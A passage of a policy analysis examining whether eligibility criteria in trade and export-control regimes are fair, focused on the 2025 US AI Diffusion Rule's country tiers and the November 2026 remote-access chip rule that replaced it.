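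### Four ways to test a condition

These cases suggest some practical checks for a criterion in any regime, including one for dangerous technology.

One test is to imagine a country the drafters did not have in mind and ask whether it could qualify. No such country could have joined Europe's drug arrangements, and none can become a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's 1967 cutoff. The German cattle clause partly passes, because Austrian farmers could have met it. But the test catches only the crudest tailoring, since a drafter can let in a few other countries and still exclude the competitors who matter.

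A more revealing test is whether the condition tracks the danger or need that is supposed to justify it. Europe's import ceiling tracks need poorly. Pakistan did not become more vulnerable when the ceiling rose from 1% to 2%, and a country with a small share of EU imports may just sell mostly to someone else. The mismatch is clearer in the 2026 regulation, which lets the EU withdraw development preferences from a country that persistently fails to take back its nationals who are in Europe illegally. Europe has a real interest in their return, but that interest has little to do with whether the country needs help diversifying its exports. In an export control regime, the danger is usually diversion, so a condition on customs enforcement fits well, while one on diplomatic alignment needs more explanation.

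If a criterion includes a numerical threshold, changing it slightly shows how much it affects which countries qualify. On the Commission's 2011 figures, raising the threshold from 1% to 2% admitted Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, while abolishing the vulnerability test altogether would have admitted only two more countries. The choice of threshold was therefore largely a choice about those three. Officials knew this, which is not suspicious in itself, since a competent drafter checks which countries will qualify. But they should be able to justify the threshold without referring to particular countries.

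Those who write a rule can also apply it to the countries already inside. The EU has agreed to do this for GSP+. Existing members that want to stay must submit new requests under the 2026 criteria by the end of 2028, though they keep their old preferences while the Commission assesses them. But under the drug arrangements, the original twelve never had to show anything. This check exposes double standards, but it cannot detect a condition modelled on the existing members, because they would all meet that condition easily. Asking more of newcomers can also be fair, as Goldschmidt argued for the nuclear group.

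Finally, an applicant should be able to change the result through its own conduct. A government can ratify a convention or hire more customs inspectors, but it cannot change the altitude of its pastures. It could have met Europe's import ceiling only by exporting less or waiting for its competitors to export more. The Grossi draft for the Nuclear Suppliers Group meets this test better, since Pakistan could have separated its civil nuclear sites from its military ones.

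Some conditions are fair even though applicants cannot realistically change whether they meet them. The EU denies its ordinary preferences to countries that the World Bank has classed as upper-middle or high income for three years in a row. Governments would not make their people poorer to qualify, but income is closely related to the need that the preferences are meant to meet. Such a condition is most doubtful when it also has little connection with the rule's purpose, as with the altitude of a cow's pasture.

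### The security exception

Trade law does not hold export controls to the standard that the drug arrangements failed. A tariff preference is a benefit that a government need not offer to anyone. WTO rules normally forbid restrictions such as export controls, and governments usually defend these controls under the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

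The article lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The action may concern fissionable materials or their source materials. It may concern trade in arms, or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment. Or the government may take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A nuclear supplier refusing to sell uranium can rely on the first situation without showing an emergency. The case is less certain for dual-use equipment going to a civilian buyer.

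For decades governments disagreed over whether anyone could review a government's use of the national security exception in trade law. A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia restricted road and rail transit from Ukraine across Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the exception left the matter entirely to its own judgement and that the panel could not examine it. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

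The panel rejected that argument. It held that whether a war or other emergency exists is an objective fact that a panel can determine, and that a political or economic dispute alone is not enough. A government may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. If they are, the government decides for itself whether they are necessary.

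Russia won because the panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were not implausible as a way to protect Russia's security. The panel did not require Russia to publish criteria or to show that it treated similar countries alike. A government that can show a genuine emergency may therefore name the countries it restricts without giving them a procedure for getting off the list.

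The ruling still left some protection against pretexts, because a panel could find that a government had relabelled an ordinary trade dispute as a security matter, or that a control had no believable connection with the danger the government cited. This is a weaker test than asking whether a condition tracks its purpose. It would catch a control on mountain cattle, but probably not a chip control that treated two equally risky countries differently.

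Enforcement is weaker still. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States appealed, arguing that security was not for the WTO to judge. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since 2019, so the rulings could not take effect. China began a WTO complaint against American chip controls, also in December 2022. South Korea's complaint against Japan, which might have shown how a panel would treat a dispute between two close partners, ended without a ruling.

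## Why did the three country tiers of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule fail?

The Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models, to any country, but exempted most sales to eighteen named partners. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. American companies had objected mainly to limits on their sales, while European officials had objected to the ranking of their countries.

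### Three tiers

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divides destinations into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts about 120 countries in the middle tier.

| | First tier | Middle tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
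| Countries | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | All others | Arms-embargoed states (Country Group D:5) and Macau |
| Advanced chips | No licence for local companies that certify how they will use them | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial |
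| Closed model weights | No licence if the host meets security conditions | Presumption of denial, unless a first-tier company hosts them securely | Presumption of denial |

A buyer's treatment depended on both its own location and that of its ultimate parent company. The Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company faced the same presumption of denial as its parent. A Polish company's subsidiary in Germany could not use the German exemption, so it would have needed a licence.

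The third tier mostly continued existing policy. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022 and to the other arms-embargoed states since 2023. The list came from arms policy, so it included Haiti alongside China and Russia.

### The choice of the eighteen

BIS said it chose these partners because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and because they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI well. In the passage on chips, BIS described this ecosystem as serving the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. But six pages later, in the passage on model weights, it described the ecosystem as serving activities with significant economic benefits.

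The first reason could have become a criterion, since a government can pass a law against diversion and hire people to enforce it. But BIS published no standard for these measures and no assessment of any country, and it left "ecosystem" undefined. It also created no procedure for joining the first tier, so a nineteenth partner could enter only if BIS amended the rule. This made the tier as closed as Europe's drug arrangements.

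The first reason is hard to accept as a full explanation, given the countries left out of the first tier. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in it, though all 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. Each member enforces the regulation separately, so BIS may have had grounds to trust German officials more than Polish ones, but it gave no evidence of this. The middle tier also included 19 of NATO's 32 members.

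BIS did not follow its own standing lists of trusted countries either. India had been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, but the new rule put it in the middle tier. Taiwan, Israel and Singapore were only in A:6, but the rule put just Taiwan in the first tier.

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the eighteen top-tier countries as members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, close NATO allies, and partners with key roles in producing AI technology, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. That description fits the list better than BIS's stated reasons do. It also explains why reform would have done little for other countries, since better customs checks would not give them a chip industry or a place in an intelligence alliance.

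The bureau had used a more open design four months earlier, in its exception for countries with equivalent controls. It could have used a similar test for AI chips, based on whether a government controlled their re-export. That test would not have satisfied the wish for a friendly ecosystem, but the governments of Poland or Singapore would have known which law to pass.

The one improvement open to governments in the middle tier was a higher national cap, which BIS could raise by up to 100% if they gave "appropriate national security assurances". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that such arrangements would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. Unlike export controls, clean energy has no direct bearing on diversion. The Bureau of Industry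 and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) had a space for countries that had given assurances, but the version of 24 January 2025 still listed none.

### The caps in TPP and in chips

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

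Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the national cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the White House also used the 50,000 figure. The table converts the other limits to chips at that rate.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
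| National cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A cap set in TPP allows fewer chips as chips improve. If a new model had twice the performance of an H100, the national cap would cover only 25,000 of them.

The small-order exemption was meant for buyers such as universities and local businesses, which need far less computing power than it takes to train a leading model. Small orders did not need a licence or count towards the national cap. BIS added together all purchases under the same ultimate parent, so a company could not avoid the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries.

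The national cap applied to larger purchases by companies without special status. It was cumulative over three years, and all such buyers in a country shared it. BIS promised to publish running totals so that companies could see how much was left. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out that every country in the tier had the same allocation. India's cap was 50,000 chips, the same as Luxembourg's. A uniform cap avoids further favouritism within the tier, but it ignores how much computing power a country can use and how well the country guards it.

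### How companies could earn validated status

Companies could exceed the national cap by becoming validated end users, a status BIS gave to data centre operators it had vetted. The conditions for this status, the part of the rule closest to eligibility criteria, appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived plain-text copy of the rule. An applicant had to have no ties to the military or intelligence services of arms-embargoed states, end its dependence on advanced chips from those states, protect its chips in transit and report where it had installed them. It also had to meet US government security standards and accept audits.

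These conditions follow the risk of diversion fairly closely, and a company could meet most of them through its own efforts. However, BIS offered two versions of the status, and where a company was headquartered determined which one it could get.

Companies from the United States and the eighteen partners could apply for universal status, a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the third tier, with no fixed ceiling. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the first tier, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with 2 million H100s, or 31.6 billion TPP, could therefore have put up to 500,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 140,000 in any one of them.

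Companies from the middle tier could apply only for national status. They needed a separate authorisation for each country and were subject to the company caps in the table. Chips covered by these authorisations did not count against the national cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS could add conditions because of a national applicant's location, but promised not to add any for universal applicants.

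National status also depended on diplomacy. Under one part of the rule, American officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting it, but another part requires a government-to-government arrangement for eligibility. On the stricter reading, a company that met every security standard would still have had to wait for its government to reach a deal with Washington.

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre with 150,000 H100s, or 2.37 billion TPP, in its home country at the end of 2025.

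- **If the company is German,** it certifies that it will not pass the chips to forbidden users or rent them to outsiders for training controlled models. It can then buy all 150,000 without a licence, and it does not have to meet the security standards for validated data centres.
- **If the company is Polish and has no special status,** it needs a licence and competes with other Polish buyers for 50,000 chips.
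- **If the company is Polish and has national status,** it can install about 100,000 chips by the end of 2025. The cap does not reach 150,000 until the second quarter of 2026. Even then, the company needs permission to train a model above the control threshold in Poland.

The Polish company would have to accept more security and still get fewer chips. BIS said it had set the company caps about 12 months behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models, so the caps were tied to a real hazard. But that hazard does not explain why the rule treats these two companies differently. If the danger is that someone will steal or misuse the chips, the Polish data centre is probably the safer one.

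### The control on closed model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on AI model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures. It chose 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored around the world, and it expected the next generation to make attacks on US security significantly easier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold.

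The control also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology. It did not cover selling access to a model over the internet, because customers who use a model this way don't get a copy.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks for the time being. Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under control, up to a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved. A developer would need no licence for a model less capable than the best open one, because there is little reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free.

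These provisions depended on the model rather than on any country, but the rules on who could host the weights went back to nationality. A company from the first tier could store them without a licence at home or in the middle tier, if its facility met three sets of conditions by 15 January 2026:

- **Data centre security:** comply with the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud services, pass an independent audit every year, have no windows in server areas, and employ round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
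- **Protection of the weights:** keep them on dedicated machines, monitor every connection through which they could leave, and limit the rate at which data can flow out.
- **Staff:** vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude people who have worked for the governments or militaries of arms-embargoed states, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The limit on outgoing data addressed theft by copying. If a connection was fast enough to leak the full model weights in six months or less, the host could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold was about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than a home internet connection.

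A middle-tier company that met all these conditions would still have faced a presumption of denial. Security determined whether a firm from a trusted country could host the weights abroad, but it could not earn a firm from elsewhere the same trust. BIS could have defended some difference in treatment, because a hostile or careless government can order a well-guarded company to hand over its files. But BIS did not show that the governments of Poland, Portugal or Singapore posed this danger.

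### Objections from allies and from industry

On the day the administration announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that it restricted some EU countries' access to chips. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They objected to the rule dividing EU members, so a higher cap for the seventeen in the second tier would not have resolved their complaint.

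The Carnegie Endowment expected diplomatic trouble over the NATO members in the middle tier and over India, which it called a key Asian partner with major technological ambitions. It warned that what American officials saw as responsible security might look to others like "the coercive imposition of U.S. values". It also thought that most countries would notice little practical effect, since few could build very large data centres. For those that could not, being in the middle tier mainly affected their standing, as exclusion from the Nuclear Suppliers Group had come to do for India after 2008.

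American companies objected to the limits themselves. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips concerned, and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". The companies' main strategic argument was that countries facing American caps would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that global companies would have to buy redundant systems for different regions and deal with more suppliers.

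Biden's officials doubted that China could fill the gap soon. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips for use at home. This was a good argument in January 2025, but it would hold only as long as China was short of chips.

The rule had some support in industry and Congress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Each company's position matched its commercial interest. Nvidia and Oracle, which opposed the rule, sell chips and computing capacity abroad, while Anthropic develops closed models that the rule would have helped protect. A House committee on China had also urged the administration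 to go ahead.

### The case for tiers as a way to bargain

The Carnegie Endowment defended the rule, with reservations, citing an earlier deal in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips there, partly because officials feared that Chinese users would gain access to them. G42, an Emirati technology company, wanted Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft, and the United States granted some licences.

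Officials thought this was a good result but too slow to repeat for every company and country, so the rule offered the same exchange on standard terms. A middle-tier company that did nothing would have to share 50,000 chips with its competitors, while one that accepted American security conditions could install up to 320,000 of its own by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the United States had substantial leverage to ask for such commitments as long as no other country could supply comparable chips in large numbers.

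This is a strong argument for caps that a company can exceed by improving its security, but a weaker one for naming eighteen partners. The incentive for G42 or its Polish equivalent came from the gap between the national cap and the company cap, and BIS could have created that gap without a first tier. The exemption gave up leverage over companies in the eighteen countries, because those companies could buy unlimited chips at home without meeting the same standards. Its main advantages were sparing trusted buyers some paperwork and avoiding a quarrel with Japan, Britain and Germany.

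The tiers could also have been used to bargain with governments if countries had been able to earn promotion. BIS offered at most a doubled cap and access to national status for local companies. The rule did not last long enough to show how many governments would have accepted. The G42 deal shows that one wealthy buyer would change suppliers for American chips after individual negotiations, but it is weak evidence of how a hundred countries would have responded to a published offer.

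### The decision not to enforce

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. BIS said it would formalise the rescission in a Federal Register notice and issue a replacement rule later.

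According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau cited unnecessary burdens on industry and diplomatic tension with countries relegated to "second-tier" status. These objections call for different remedies. Published criteria for the first tier might have satisfied Poland or Portugal, but Nvidia and Oracle would still have faced caps in every country that failed to qualify. Higher caps would have pleased the companies but left the country ranking in place. The change of administration also mattered, since the new one had no stake in defending a rule its predecessor had issued in its last week.

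The administration rejected the ranking of friendly countries, but it kept the list of hostile countries behind the third tier and the controls aimed at China. On the day it dropped the tiers, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that companies and individuals might need its permission before helping to train AI models for parties headquartered in arms-embargoed states or Macau. It also warned buyers that using three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* concluded that the government still aimed to keep American AI technology from adversaries.

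Dropping the rule without repealing it left exporters unsure which controls still applied. Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in arms-embargoed states or Macau had needed a licence for advanced chips. The 2025 rule moved the most powerful chips from that provision into its worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. This may have looked like a gap in the controls. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

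## Does the US chip rule of November 2026 target a hazard or a list of countries?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after deciding not to enforce it. The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has no tiers. One part controls how data centres in any foreign country may use advanced chips. This part targets a hazard fairly closely, although it identifies the hazard partly by a customer's nationality. Another part requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it is a country list with a stated reason but no clear test.

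BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS can revise it after reading public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

### Renting chips abroad

American chip controls had mostly applied to hardware. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them from a data centre in another country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies from restricted states had been able to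 do this in places including parts of South-East Asia.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed state (Country Group D:5). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 D:5 states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

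The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or 380 chips with twice the performance. This is less than half the 2025 rule's small-order exemption of about 1,700 H100s a year.

The control depends on both the number of chips rented and the nationality of the companies renting them. Suppose a data centre in Germany has 100,000 H100s. It can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and the rest to Japanese ones without triggering the control. If it rents 800 to Chinese companies, its chip suppliers need a licence. If it rents all 100,000 to a Japanese company for that company's own work, no one needs a licence.

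Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them.

The control still applies after the chips arrive. If an operator later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

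The limit is low for a rule about training advanced models. Twelve million TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That much computing power, running nonstop at full speed, would take just over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the 2025 control on model weights. The low limit makes more sense for BIS's concern about companies running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

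### Headquarters as a sign of danger

BIS cites dangers including cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. These depend on what customers do with the chips, which a data centre operator may be unable to observe. The operator can more easily find out where a customer's parent company is based. The parent's location also matters because a government can put pressure on companies in its territory, whatever those companies intend.

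However, where a company is headquartered is an imprecise measure of danger. Haiti is in D:5, so a Haitian bank would count towards the limit just as a Chinese military contractor would. A Swiss company with a dangerous project of its own would not count.

The rule is designed to catch front companies. It covers renting to a Japanese company if that company is training models for a Chinese one or supplying models to it, according to a law firm's reading of the text, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers must also obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not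 give companies access to this information.

One exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips. Restricted companies may rent more than 12 million TPP without triggering the control if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content do not qualify, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Product suggestions in an online shop pose little military danger, so the exemption fits the rule's purpose well. But BIS will need a way to check that no one uses the chips for other work.

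For everything else above the limit, BIS reviews licence applications case by case. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule leaves open which factors BIS will consider. A Chinese company with a harmless project can therefore apply, but it does not know what evidence would be enough.

The data-centre control applies equally to American, German and Singaporean operators. WilmerHale points out that it has no exception for data centres run by US-headquartered companies. The lack of an exception makes it hard for a restricted company to evade the control by renting from an American cloud provider abroad.

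The data-centre control may be legally vulnerable. BIS backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. If a court struck down the control on remote access, the licences for named countries might well survive, because they cover shipments of chips, which BIS has long regulated. The United States would then be left with the part of the rule that relies more on naming countries.

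### The five countries

Chips going to the five named countries generally need a licence even if no restricted company will use them. A supplier filling a Malaysian university's order for a few H100s, for example, must now apply to BIS. The rule raises the number of destinations where all advanced chip shipments need a licence from about 40 to about 45, by Legal 500's count.

BIS describes the five countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Its summary of the rule does not define normal risk or compare the five with other countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary does not include a standard for adding countries or a procedure for removing them.

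When reviewing licence applications, BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and its coordination with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The last two factors bear directly on diversion, and a government can improve both. But they help decide individual applications, not whether the country belongs on the list, so a country could tighten its controls, receive more licences and still remain listed. Under the 2024 exception for equivalent controls, by contrast, a government's reforms could change its country's status.

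BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their status in US export controls. A lower status could reduce the flow of chips to a country with poor controls, but import restrictions would put pressure on its government by hurting exporters that may have nothing to do with chips.

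### The evidence of diversion

Supporters of the rule say it closes a loophole. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. But evidence that Chinese companies rented chips abroad mainly supports the worldwide control on data centres. To justify requiring additional licences for five countries, BIS would need evidence that chips leave those countries illegally, or reach forbidden users inside them, more often than elsewhere.

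The two problems overlap somewhat, because BIS now says that some rentals already needed a licence. Its older controls cover chips exported "for" a restricted company. In the new rule, BIS interprets this to include cases where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's statements about past rentals can be contested. If BIS is right, some rentals that companies thought were legal were violations.

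There is some public evidence of suspicious physical shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Like South Korea's record of detected violations, the case can support either side, since smugglers may have used Singapore but Singapore prosecuted the suspects.

Malaysia has also tightened its rules. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips. Shortly before BIS released the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These measures address the two factors about export controls and enforcement that BIS will weigh in licence reviews. No published standard specifies how much more Malaysia must do to come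 off the list.

BIS's summary gives no separate evidence for Brazil, Indonesia or Thailand. The agency may have intelligence it cannot disclose, but outsiders cannot tell whether these three pose a greater risk than countries where BIS requires no such licence.

The treatment of China itself makes the choice harder to explain. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began allowing case-by-case review for some chips going to users in China and Macau, if the transaction meets certain conditions. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Under the new requirement, a Singaporean company ordering H200s also faces case-by-case review, although it does not have to meet the special conditions for sales to China. The requirement does not ban sales to the five countries, but it subjects even their lowest-risk buyers to the same general form of review as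 some Chinese buyers.

### Two data centres in Singapore

Two planned data centres in Singapore would each hold 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP. They would have the same guards, equipment and customers, but a Singaporean company owns one and an American company owns the other. The table shows what each would need.

| Use of the chips | Singaporean owner | American owner |
|---|---|---|
| No restricted customers | Licence for the chips, reviewed case by case | No licence; monthly reports to BIS |
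| 500 chips (7.9 million TPP) rented to Chinese companies | Licence for the chips | No licence; monthly reports to BIS |
| 1,000 chips (15.8 million TPP) rented to Chinese companies for training models | Licence under both the Singapore and data-centre controls | Licence under the data-centre control |
| 1,000 chips rented to Chinese companies only for recommender systems | Licence for the chips and a report on the arrangement | Monthly reports and a report on the arrangement |

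In the first two cases, the difference comes entirely from ownership. BIS exempts shipments to the five countries if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must report the parties to the transactions, the chips' destinations and their quantities each month. A German-owned data centre in Singapore would need the same licence as the Singaporean one, but the Singaporean company could build in Germany without one.

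One reason to trust American owners more is that US authorities can investigate and punish the parent company. The monthly reports also help BIS trace the chips, but BIS could demand the same reports from a Singaporean buyer as a condition of exemption. American ownership does not stop an employee from stealing chips or a customer from lying about its own clients. A Singaporean company with better security than its American rival would still need the licence.

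The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can equip data centres in the five countries without waiting for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review an application. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States is committed to spreading its technology abroad for legitimate business. This makes a commercial purpose for the exemption plausible but does not prove it. The advantage may not last, because the US president has raised the possibility of restricting data centres that American companies operate abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

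### Separate terms for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates shows how a country can receive better terms for political reasons. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export rules for the country by name. The change covered AI chips, some military goods and commercial satellites, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that it opened the way for the Emirati government to receive AI chips and oil and gas technology without a licence.

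The US gave a political reason for upgrading the UAE's export status, as the headline of Combs (2026) shows: *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership*. Its 2018 decision to upgrade India's status rested partly on similar grounds.

The November rule kept the arrangement. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. BIS requires no licence if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. The worldwide control on data centres still applies, so an Emirati data centre cannot freely rent thousands of H100s to Chinese companies.

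Better terms for the UAE could be justified on security grounds if the approved companies accepted conditions like those G42 met to get American chips. If BIS published such conditions, companies in Singapore or Malaysia could try to meet them too. But a defence partnership does not itself show that a country prevents diversion, and Singaporean companies cannot earn one.

### Chip designers outside the trusted groups

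Many chip designers have no factories and pay other companies to make their chips. A Chinese company blocked from buying advanced chips could instead try to have its own designs made abroad, perhaps through a company in another country. The November rule tightens existing controls on this contract manufacturing. Factories and packaging companies need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any destination unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized".

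Companies headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot be authorised designers. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israel and expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

A:1 broadly follows membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Turkey is a member and Israel is not, so a Turkish designer could meet the location condition but an Israeli one could not. Indian designers can meet it too, since India is in both groups. Wassenaar membership is some evidence of a country's controls, but little evidence of whether a particular designer is secretly working for a Chinese company.

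Israeli designers can seek individual approval despite the list. Under an earlier rule, issued in April, a company can ask to become an approved designer, and a review committee decides (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A company's location therefore determines whether it must go through individual approval but does not bar it altogether. This is fairer than the 2025 tiers, which gave middle-tier companies no route to equal treatment. Its fairness in practice will depend on what evidence the committee demands and how quickly it acts.

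### Repeal of the control on model weights

The rule also removed the 2025 control on the weights of powerful closed models. This had little immediate effect because BIS had never enforced the control, but it ended the attempt to license transfers of the models themselves.

The remaining controls focus on computing power. A data centre generally needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s for training a model. A developer that sent the same company the weights of a comparable model would no longer need a licence under the export classification for model weights, which has been removed, although other export controls might still apply. The data-centre control partly compensates, because Holland & Knight reads it as covering customers that use rented chips to supply models to restricted companies. The control offers less protection once such a company has its own copy of the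 weights and can run the model on its own chips.

The repeal also removed the special validation programme for data centres. A Polish company no longer needs validated status to buy 150,000 H100s for a data centre in Poland, as long as it stays within the limit on restricted customers. This resolves the complaint of the European countries in the middle tier. Companies in the five named countries lost one way to qualify through better security, though an older, more general validation programme remains available.

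### Pax Silica

The United States has also chosen its technology partners through diplomacy. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supply chains for AI, chips and the materials they require. India was absent at the launch but joined in February 2026, and the partnership has since widened.

The founding declaration sets out shared aims for secure supply chains but no standard that a country must meet to join. India's export controls are unlikely to have changed enough in about ten weeks to explain its entry, so diplomacy is the more likely reason. Admitting a country for diplomatic reasons is less troubling in a partnership than in a licensing rule, since governments usually choose their partners. It would become a problem if the United States used membership as evidence that a country's data centres were safe.

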